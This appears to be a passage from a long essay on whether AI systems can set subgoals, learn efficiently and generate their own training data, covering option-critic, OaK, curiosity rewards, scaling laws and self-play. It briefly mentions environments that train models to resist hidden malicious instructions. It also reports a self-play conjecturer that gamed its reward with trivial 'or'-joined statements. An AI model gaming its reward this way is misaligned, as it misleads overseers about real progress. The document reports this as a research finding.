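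Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage to counteract this. If continuing is worth 0.800 and the best alternative 0.805, the advantage is −0.005, which would encourage the agent to stop. Adding 0.01 makes it +0.005, so the agent continues. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) instead penalizes the agent by a fixed amount whenever it switches options. If the penalty is 0.1, an option that lasts one step incurs 0.1 per step, while one that lasts ten steps incurs 0.01 per step.

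Too strong a correction causes the opposite failure, in which the agent stays with one option for nearly the whole task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured both failures in the four-room world. They trained each method for 5,000 attempts, with ten separate runs. Every method always reached the goal in the end, but the options were very different:

| Method | Steps per option | Endings per attempt | Steps to the goal |
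|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic with no correction | 1.5 | 17.1 | 26.6 |
| Fixed charge of 0.01 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 30.2 |
| Charge that depends on the option's duration | 27.3 | 1.6 | 68.7 |
| Charge that depends on what switching would lose | 3.0 | 6.7 | 19.1 |

The last row is the researchers' own method. It sets the charge to the gap in value between the current option and its best alternative, or to zero if some alternative is at least as good. The agent therefore keeps to an option while it is clearly the best and otherwise switches freely. In a second test, the agent had to guide a ball through a maze, and the researchers moved the target halfway through. Over the next ten attempts, their method succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed charge and 15% for the duration-based one.

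An option that lasts three steps is a very short plan, and Ammoura and colleagues say their results don't show the options specialising in meaningful parts of the task. The difficulty comes from the objective, because single moves are enough to solve any task of this kind perfectly, and an agent with unlimited time to think doesn't need subgoals. Subgoals can save time and experience for an agent that has limited amounts of both, but the task's reward doesn't measure those savings unless the developer adds a term for them.

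### Giving each subgoal its own reward

Many methods avoid this problem by giving each option its own objective. One example is skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues describe. It works backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, and learns which situations that option usually succeeds from. Reaching any of those situations becomes the subgoal of a second option, and so on until the chain extends back to the starting point. If the goal is to get through a locked gate, the first option might work only when the agent has the key, so the second option's subgoal would be to get the key.

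In skill chaining, subgoals depend on what the agent has found it can already do, not on a list someone has written. This contradicts the strong reading of premise 1, that no system that learns from reward could set a subgoal. The method can only work backwards from a goal that has been reached, so it relies on successful exploration or demonstrations. It also requires goals that are either reached or not, which rules out aims such as running as fast as possible.

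Sutton and colleagues take subgoals from features instead. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the agent's situation, such as whether it is in a doorway. The agent estimates how good a situation is by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. For each chosen feature, the program sets a subtask: collect as much of the ordinary reward as possible, and stop somewhere good where this feature is high. The value of stopping is

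stopping value = estimated value + (bonus weight − current weight) × feature

The bonus weight is one of the highest values the feature's weight takes over time, so the option prepares the agent for times when the feature matters a lot. If a feature's weight never changed, the agent could learn its value once and would gain nothing from a subtask.

In the two-room world, the doorway feature is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. At the start of learning, all estimated values and weights are 0. With a bonus weight of 1, stopping in the doorway is worth 0 + (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. Rewards count for 1% less with each step of delay, so a 12-step route around the penalty area is worth about 0.90. Each step in the penalty area loses a whole point, so the learned option avoids the shortcut through it. When Sutton and colleagues raised the bonus weight to 100, reaching the doorway sooner outweighed the penalties,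 and the option went straight through the penalty area.

These subtasks are called reward-respecting because the agent keeps collecting the main task's rewards and penalties while it pursues the subgoal. Even a sensible subgoal can be useless if the agent learns a bad way of reaching it. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single moves alone, but planning with an option that simply took the shortest path to the doorway was slower than planning with no option.

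The researchers also tried a four-room world in which moves failed to go as intended a third of the time. Planning was again fastest with reward-respecting options, ahead of shortest-path options and two other kinds, one of them from the option-critic. Planning with single moves started slowly but ended slightly ahead of everything else on the researchers' measure, though they say the difference may not be significant.

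### How much of OaK exists

Sutton's design for a complete agent, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), extends this method. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, published an outline with a repeating sequence of five steps:

1. The agent creates a new feature.
2. It poses the subproblem of achieving that feature.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem, which gives it an option.
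4. It learns a model of what the option does.
5. It plans with the model.

The results can suggest further features, which lead to more abstract subproblems. A household robot might first learn to grip a handle, then open a door, and then fetch something from another room. If the sequence worked without help, the system would set its own subgoals, limited only by its computing power.

The 2022 experiments cover steps 2 to 5, but Sutton and colleagues ran these steps one after another, not all together as OaK requires, and only in small grids. They also chose the doorway features themselves, so humans still made the most interesting decision. They call building subtasks from features "the most unproved" part of their work. When Sutton presented OaK at a conference in 2025, he rated progress on each part. Some parts seemed finished, and others would be finished if networks could reliably learn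 continually. For others, he had many ideas but no specific proposal. In May 2026, OaK was still a "proposed solution" in an MIT lecture reported by the student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options* (2026) notes that with standard methods, an agent needs more experience to learn each new skill as its collection of skills grows. In the paper's method, which resembles OaK's fourth and fifth steps, the agent learns a model of what its skills do and uses it to rule out many of them before trying them in the world.

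### Plans in words

Language models set subgoals in a much simpler way, by writing them down. An agent asked to speed up a slow website may write that it will find the slowest page, look for the database query responsible, rewrite the query and measure again. This plan stays in the model's input and influences what the model does next. Developers don't have to train a separate policy for each subgoal, because the same weights produce the plan and carry it out.

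The ability to set subgoals comes first from pretraining. Human text is full of recipes, repair manuals, project plans and proofs that begin with a smaller result. A model that learns to continue such text also learns how people divide up tasks. Reinforcement learning then favours the divisions that work. In the earlier example of eight attempts, if both correct answers began by splitting the problem into cases, training would make that opening more likely, even though the checker looked only at the final answers. Training can also reinforce a useless opening that happens to precede a correct answer, but over thousands of problems, useful openings should precede correct answers more often.

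This avoids the difficulty that hampered the option-critic, because people have already written at length about how tasks divide into parts and the model doesn't have to discover this from scratch. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that transfer this knowledge to other learners, for example by using a language model to evaluate an agent's progress or to write the reward for a skill as code.

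A written plan may still not help an agent. *AIvilization v0* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated society, tested agents with and without a component that planned along several branches. When the goal was to manufacture computer chips, agents with the component made an average of 6.14 and agents without it made 6.15. Simple planning was enough for this clear goal. When given a deliberately vague instruction to explore, agents with the component tried a wider variety of actions relative to the time they spent acting.

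Longer tasks are a better test. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) mentions this result and cites Anthropic's figures that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Neither figure measures planning directly, and some of the division of labour may come from scaffolding that people wrote. But it is hard to see how a system could do days of original mathematics, or lead a piece of research, if people had to supply every subgoal.

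The model chooses the items on the website agent's list, although the scaffolding may have to keep supplying the goal, as Riemer and Peter say. The model may have copied the habit of dividing up tasks from human text, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it. People also learn to plan from parents, teachers and colleagues, and an apprentice taught by a master still decides how to divide up the next job.

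An agent has set a subgoal if nobody gave it that aim, if the aim changes what it does next, and if it drops the aim when it stops helping. For example, an agent that is rewriting a query to reduce a delay would meet this standard if it stopped when it found that large images were the cause. Writing a list of aims and then ignoring it would not be enough, and the chip-making result shows why researchers have to check whether an agent's list affects what it does. By this standard, even today's reward-trained systems can set subgoals, though how well they do so on unfamiliar tasks is a matter of degree.

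### Rewards for curiosity

All these systems start with a goal from outside. A system can also generate goals, if its developers reward it for something other than success at a particular task. The best-known approach is to reward surprise. The agent predicts what will happen after each action and earns the square of its error:

curiosity reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

Suppose a robot's reward is the square of its prediction error. It finds a switch and predicts that pressing it will leave the room dark, recorded as 0. The light comes on, recorded as 1, so the reward is (1 − 0)² = 1. After some practice, it predicts 0.9 and the reward falls to 0.01, so it does better to look for something else it can't yet predict. No one told it to investigate switches. A well-known weakness of this rule is that random static on a television stays unpredictable, so the robot can keep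 collecting reward by watching it without learning anything.

Another approach rewards an agent for acquiring skills that differ from one another. In a method called Diversity Is All You Need, which Klissarov and colleagues explain, the program picks a skill number at random and the agent acts. A second network then tries to guess the number from the situations the agent visits. The reward is

reward = log(probability the guesser gives to the right skill) − log(probability of picking that skill)

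The program picks each of four skills with probability 0.25. If the guesser gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.28. If the guesser does no better than chance, the reward is 0. The agent can therefore earn reward only by making each skill lead somewhere recognisably different.

Some of the resulting skills had unpredictable effects, which made them hard to combine. A later method, Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills, also rewards the agent for skills whose results it can predict. In one experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, it produced six skills that no task reward had specified, and these moved the robot along clearly different paths. A higher-level policy can later choose among such skills when the agent is given a task, and in most of this work it does so in a separate stage.

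People wrote the rules in all these cases, but that indirect influence doesn't mean the systems can't set their own goals, since people set theirs with a curiosity that evolved and that they didn't choose. A more serious problem is that none of these rules measures whether a goal is worth pursuing. A rule that rewards surprise also rewards watching static, and one that rewards diversity also rewards walking in six different directions. A scientist's curiosity is more selective, and nobody has found a formula for it.

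### Which questions are worth asking?

Mathematics shows how much that selectivity matters, because proof checkers have largely solved the problem of verifying answers. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that AI can now prove important theorems but saw "very little evidence either way" on whether it can ask good questions.

Ord begins by noting that more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones by going through them all before the stars burned out. An ability to judge how interesting a question is would not be enough either, since there isn't time to look at each one. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the promising questions without considering the rest.

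Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit of information, so if a theorem takes 300 bits to state, the question already contains 299 of them. This shows that choosing a statement takes a lot of information, but it doesn't show that choosing takes most of the work. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is short enough to write in a margin, but proving it took more than three centuries.

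It is hard to train models to ask good questions because there is no good benchmark for questions, and so no verifiable reward. Unless models picked up the skill from pretraining or while learning to prove things, Ord sees no reason to expect them to have it. Ord says the same of founding new fields, such as probability theory. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. Ord adds that AI may acquire these abilities too, perhaps very soon, so the argument is only about current evidence.

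Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discuss the same obstacle in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview. Their main example is group theory, the study of symmetry, which grew out of attempts to solve fifth-degree equations. In the eighteenth century Lagrange suggested looking at symmetries but did not solve the problem. Later the teenage Évariste Galois developed the idea much further, but the French academy rejected his papers. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the theory's value, so a training program would have had to either wait that long for the right verdict or give Galois a low score based on the views of contemporary experts. Sanderson expects that if models do learn to pose good conjectures, the first sign will be a change in how mathematicians talk about the models, not a benchmark score.

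The number theorist Ken Ono took a firmer view than Ord. At a May 2025 meeting where mathematicians were writing difficult problems for AI, he said that researchers would never be obsolete because "an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". That interview, Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, predates the major proofs of 2026. But in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) the following April, after joining the AI company Axiom Math and acquiring shares in it, Ono still hoped that AI would take over routine work and leave people free for "the deeper questions". Many mathematicians work this way. At an OpenAI forum, Terence Tao described settling on a statement that seems true and then asking an AI to try to prove it.

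Other remarks by Ono make the division less clear. He says that computers found the patterns that gave the first hints of a recent result, a family of formulas that detect prime numbers. He also explains that a good question is often a small step towards a problem that is too hard to solve directly, and that there may be 30 such questions over 20 or 30 years. These questions are subgoals, and a developer could reward a model for asking them by checking whether an answer helps to prove the larger theorem. The argument from missing rewards therefore applies mainly to questions that open up a new subject, and much less to those that advance a known one.

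The Decoder's news article *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's broader objection that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so is incapable of real discovery. His claim is too strong as a general statement about evaluation, since the models that solved Countdown puzzles learned to check their own solutions. It is more plausible for research questions, where even experts may not recognise a good one for decades.

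Patel replies to Ord that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is valuable partly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better. Working through thousands of unremarkable ideas would add little to mathematics, but in AI research a few of them might produce an improvement. Patel also observes that deep learning has advanced for more than a decade without much new theory.

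Self-improvement probably doesn't have to wait for machines with a mathematician's taste in problems. People can state a target once, such as a lower training loss or a higher score on a coding test, and a system can pursue it through a long series of subgoals. But progress is harder to check in machine learning than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively with little computation, while a test of a new training method may need a great deal, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. When each test takes a lot of computation, a system needs some ability to guess which ideas are worth testing.

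Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. A friend of Patel's at an AI company thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because its main technique, attention, was already known. A system good at combining known ideas might have found it sooner. But researchers had already identified the problem it solved, how to train networks in parallel on long sequences of text.

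## How much data does current learning need?

Premise 2 of the sceptics' argument is that systems like today's cannot pursue goals for which training data are lacking. The more data a learner needs, the more often it will run short. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. By most measures people are far more sample-efficient than machines, though the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts.

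### Words

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to the forum essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the rounded figure for a child.

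This ratio overstates how much text a network needs to learn a language. Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, though they could train on them repeatedly. The best entries beat Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words, on tests of grammar and language understanding. So a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The remaining trillions of words probably serve mostly to teach things children don't know, such as case law, organic chemistry and programming languages. Many entrants also tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but this rarely helped much.

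### Years of StarCraft

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In 2019 it reached the game's highest league and ranked above 99.8% of human players. According to a 2025 forum essay, AlphaStar had 60,000 years of practice, while even a human professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years. The essay concluded that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

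DeepMind's own account doesn't support the figure of 60,000. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give no total in years, but their description allows one to work it out. They trained twelve agents side by side for 44 days. For each agent, the training program processed about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, so about 25,000 of them were new. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of play. For one agent, this gives

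25,000 × 0.37 × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days ≈ 1,100 years

and for all twelve about 13,400 years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* has nearly the same total, 13,300. Even if one counted every repeated step as new practice, the total would be only about 27,000.

An earlier version beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 with less data. Each of its agents had at most 200 years of play, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). But that version played only one of the game's three factions, on one map, and didn't have to move a camera to see what was happening.

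The table compares these figures with the essay's 23 years and with a more realistic career of eight hours a day for ten years, which is 3.3 years of continuous play.

| What counts as AlphaStar's practice | Years of play | Ratio to 23 human years | Ratio to 3.3 human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, early version | up to 200 | 9 | 60 |
| One agent, final version | 1,100 | 48 | 330 |
| All twelve agents, final version | 13,400 | 580 | 4,000 |
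| The forum essay's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 18,000 |

The whole league is a better measure of how much practice the skill took than a single agent is, because only three of the twelve agents went on to play people. Three others were there to find weaknesses in those three, and the remaining six to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. One reason to count a single agent is that professionals also learn from strong opponents, and nobody adds the opponents' hours to theirs. The essay's ratio is more than four times too high on its own assumption about human practice. However, the essay deliberately assumed more human practice than is realistic, and with a realistic career the league again needs thousands of times as much practice as a professional.

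AlphaStar also learned from 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of play. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in smaller experiments, the resulting agent was rated 149, compared with 418 for the game's very easy built-in opponent and 1,540 for the agent that made full use of human data. This is better evidence for premise 2 than any of the ratios, because in practice the system could hardly learn the game from reward alone, but it comes from only one system, built in 2019.

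### Do earlier learning and evolution explain the gap?

The main objection in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is that people bring a great deal of knowledge to a new task, while a neural network usually starts from random weights. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the redrawn version.

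A fairer comparison would use a network that, like a person, already has general knowledge. A pretrained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input, much as a person can. But it loses what it learned when the example leaves the input, and teaching it a lasting skill still takes much more data than a person needs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that to teach a pretrained model one more kind of office work, hundreds of experts write examples and marking schemes. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

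Evolution is a weaker reason than earlier learning to discount the gap in data use between people and models. The human genome holds at most 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so people can't be born with the equivalent of a pretrained network. Evolution may instead have found good learning rules and drives. These would help explain the gap, but they would still be an advantage in learning, and engineers might copy them.

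The senses might account for more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of information a second. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, so most of those bits can't be necessary.

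In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that a teenager's earlier life should count as training data. But Byrnes points out that the comparison still favours people, because no known algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thought it about 60% likely that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Even on this optimistic guess, the method would need far more driving practice than a teenager does.

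EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a game and then plans with those predictions. With two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to search for a long time, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000. People's advantage therefore varies too much from task to task for a single ratio to describe it.

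### How loss falls with more data

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which people call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is not perfectly predictable.

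Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, and its total loss is about 1.94. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 0.82, which lowers the loss by 0.029, to 1.91. A second doubling needs twice as many extra tokens but lowers the loss by only 0.024, to 1.88. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024, but the returns still diminish.

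Another explanation of people's efficiency is that brains are big, and the formula helps to test it. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of weights in the largest current models. Bigger models do need less data to reach the same loss, but the formula limits the saving. When a developer balances size and data to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which reduces the data it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the factor at about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near infinite size, and it describes only one family of networks, but a saving of this order is much smaller than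 the gap between people and models, which is a factor of thousands.

In 2022, Chinchilla used 20 tokens for each weight, and this became a rule of thumb. Developers have since abandoned it because it minimises only the cost of training. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model. Small models are cheaper to run, so it makes sense to train them on far more text than the rule recommends. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per weight. Leading models now exceed the 2022 ratio by up to 100 times, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 study *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Current practice therefore uses more data than learning requires, and some of the gap between how much data models and people use is due to a business decision.

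### Is the text running out?

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens and forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text.

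The first date has passed, and progress has continued. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, believes that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace (Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026)). It is too early to judge the second forecast. The largest training sets that developers of open models have disclosed contain up to 40 trillion tokens, about 13% of the estimated stock. Leading companies keep their totals secret, and outside guesses range from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which could be anywhere from a small share of the stock to most of it.

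Developers can also reuse text. Training on a collection four times lowers the loss almost as much as training once on four times as much new text. Dozens of passes work less well than training on a larger collection, even one of lower average quality. Villalobos and colleagues already included repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so it doesn't add to that total. To get more text than that, developers have to pay people to write it or have models generate it.

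### Better data or better architectures?

If good text is scarce, it matters whether past progress came from better text or from better ways of learning. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models on combinations of these and measured how much computation each model needed to reach a given score on a set of ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

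When Patel and Han changed both at once, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain they would have got if the two separate gains had multiplied.

These models were tiny, trained with millions of times less computation than a commercial model. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Much work on architectures was also meant to let developers train enormous models without the process breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small experiments. However, other evidence supports the study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly at large scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also credits data with part of the success of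 reinforcement learning, because models had to become good enough through pretraining to earn some reward at the start. It also reports signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more.

Most of the text collections in the study were different selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gains came largely from better selection. An AI system can't make people write more, but it could test filters for selecting text the way machine learning researchers do, by training models and comparing their scores. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that these researchers do this work without being experts in anything else.

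Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes a less orderly process, in which researchers explore the data and follow hunches. In one project, a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also happened to improve its mathematics. A system that tried thousands of datasets would make some lucky finds too, but each trial is expensive at large scale. A fixed stock of text also contains only so much that is worth selecting.

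### Could a better learning algorithm remove the need?

In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* described a dispute over how much the shortage of data will matter. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects it to slow self-improvement from the beginning. AI research, he argues, depends on skills that people learn at work and rarely write down, such as judging which experiments are worth running, managing huge computing clusters and making the chips. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

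Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. Some of its environments teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. Experts in such attacks have to write the tasks for these environments, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He warns that companies that hurry the work will get "slop", but acknowledges that this could change.

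Davidson thinks AI researchers could get around the problem by finding a learning algorithm that needs far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. In his Forethought essay, he distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero trained networks that mastered each game, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. An algorithm developed on tasks inside a data centre would therefore probably work on tasks outside it, and collecting the data it needed for the rest of the economy might take only a few months.

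*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay from two months before the dispute, answers this by arguing that the relevant data do not exist for most tasks, and that even a superb learner can learn nothing without data. Models are trained on plenty of advice about how to raise money for a company, but there is no public archive of people doing it, as there is for programming. Some facts don't exist until somebody acts, such as how customers will respond to a product nobody has yet offered them.

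This shows that a system would have to gather experience, but not that it would need much. New employees also have no data about their jobs until they start work. To conclude that the delay would be long, Reed must also assume either that even an efficient learner would gather experience slowly or that researchers could not develop one in a laboratory. He argues for the second. He says researchers couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. Automatic tests can mislead. According to Reed, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular coding test. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which requires no data from the wider economy. Success would be good evidence of faster learning, though perhaps not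 of the ability to run a company.

AI companies can also collect training data on AI research unusually easily, because they can watch their own researchers work and ask them for help. But Davidson agrees that examples of good research judgement are much scarcer than examples of code, and that this could delay the automation of research. His argument requires systems that still learn inefficiently to discover the efficient algorithm, even as their training data covers less and less of the current field. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of pages about it, but there would be no such literature on a technique that an AI system had just invented.

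Davidson accepts that such problems would slow self-improvement but thinks they would slow every round by about the same proportion. If three successive rounds would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% penalty makes them 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if each round instead had a fixed delay of six months to wait for new data from factories or customers, the three would take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later round could take less than six. Davidson therefore has to assume that a system can collect experience faster as it improves. That may well be possible if the experience comes from running programs, but testing a new crop takes a growing season however capable the system is.

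## Can a system produce the training data it lacks?

A system that could produce its own training data wouldn't need people to supply it. Game-playing programs have trained this way for decades. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the method from TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the 1990s, to AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without any human games.

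In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the result. AlphaZero started with only the rules. It searched ahead before each move, so the move it played was usually better than the one its network would have picked immediately. Training then made the network more likely to pick that move without searching, and better at predicting the winner. The next search used this stronger network and found stronger moves.

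Go suits this method because its rules allow far more positions than any program could exhaust and determine the result of every game, so people don't have to supply positions or judge who won. The opponent is also always as strong as the learner, so the games never become too easy. Exact rules aren't always enough, though. StarCraft also has a clear winner, but AlphaStar played very badly without human games to learn from.

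### A model that writes its own problems

Programming has no opponent, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write them. The same model plays two roles, proposer and solver, and each round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input for it.
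2. Python runs the program twice. If the program crashes or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise, the output is the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks its answer.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
5. Training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded problems and solutions more likely.

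If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75, and if it succeeds in 7, the proposer receives 0.125. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for problems that the solver solves only occasionally.

One of the paper's programs sorts a list, multiplies the first number by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the output is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20. The system can turn such a program into three kinds of problem: predicting the output, finding an input that gives 20, or writing the program from a description and some examples. Python computes the answers, so the model can set itself problems that it can't yet solve reliably.

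Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. They trained several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open programming model, for 500 steps, then tested them on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Weights in the model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after |
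|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 | 35.0, 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 | 40.2, 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 | 40.1, 53.3 |

The 7-billion-weight model finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. Self-play, with no problems supplied by people, also raised the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size, which doesn't specialise in programming, from 39.8 to 46.8. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 46.7 after training on about a million examples and a further 150,000 problems for reinforcement learning, though Alibaba was also training it for many other uses.

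"Zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned Python and mathematics from human text. A weaker starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained only 3.2 points. On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest Qwen model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

### Longer runs

Five hundred steps is a short run. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), systems of this type improve quickly and then become unstable, because the proposer increasingly generates trivial or unsolvable problems.

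In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B for much longer to find out why progress stops. The model writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The researchers gave it 3,323 theorems and ran 200 rounds of self-play. In each round, one copy of the model, the solver, attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler related statement for it to practise on.

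At first the conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, as in *Absolute Zero*. Over a long run, its statements became useless. More than 80% of them were strings of alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of them, but this did little to help it prove the original theorems. The researchers therefore added a third copy, the guide, which scored each statement for clarity and relevance to the unproved theorem:

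conjecturer's reward = (1 − solver's success rate) × guide's score

The reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the statement was among the easiest 30%.

With the guide, self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. It later proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never proved, though in a run about twice as long. After 200 rounds, it had proved more theorems than a DeepSeek model almost 100 times larger could prove in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then.

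Progress still slowed, and the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the guide. Some of the remaining third may be impossible to prove, because a program translated the problems into Lean and may have made mistakes that the researchers' filter missed. But the curve fits Sublime's prediction that each round of self-training would add less than the last. The limit applies to one size of model with a fixed guide, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder theorems to require the guide to improve as well.

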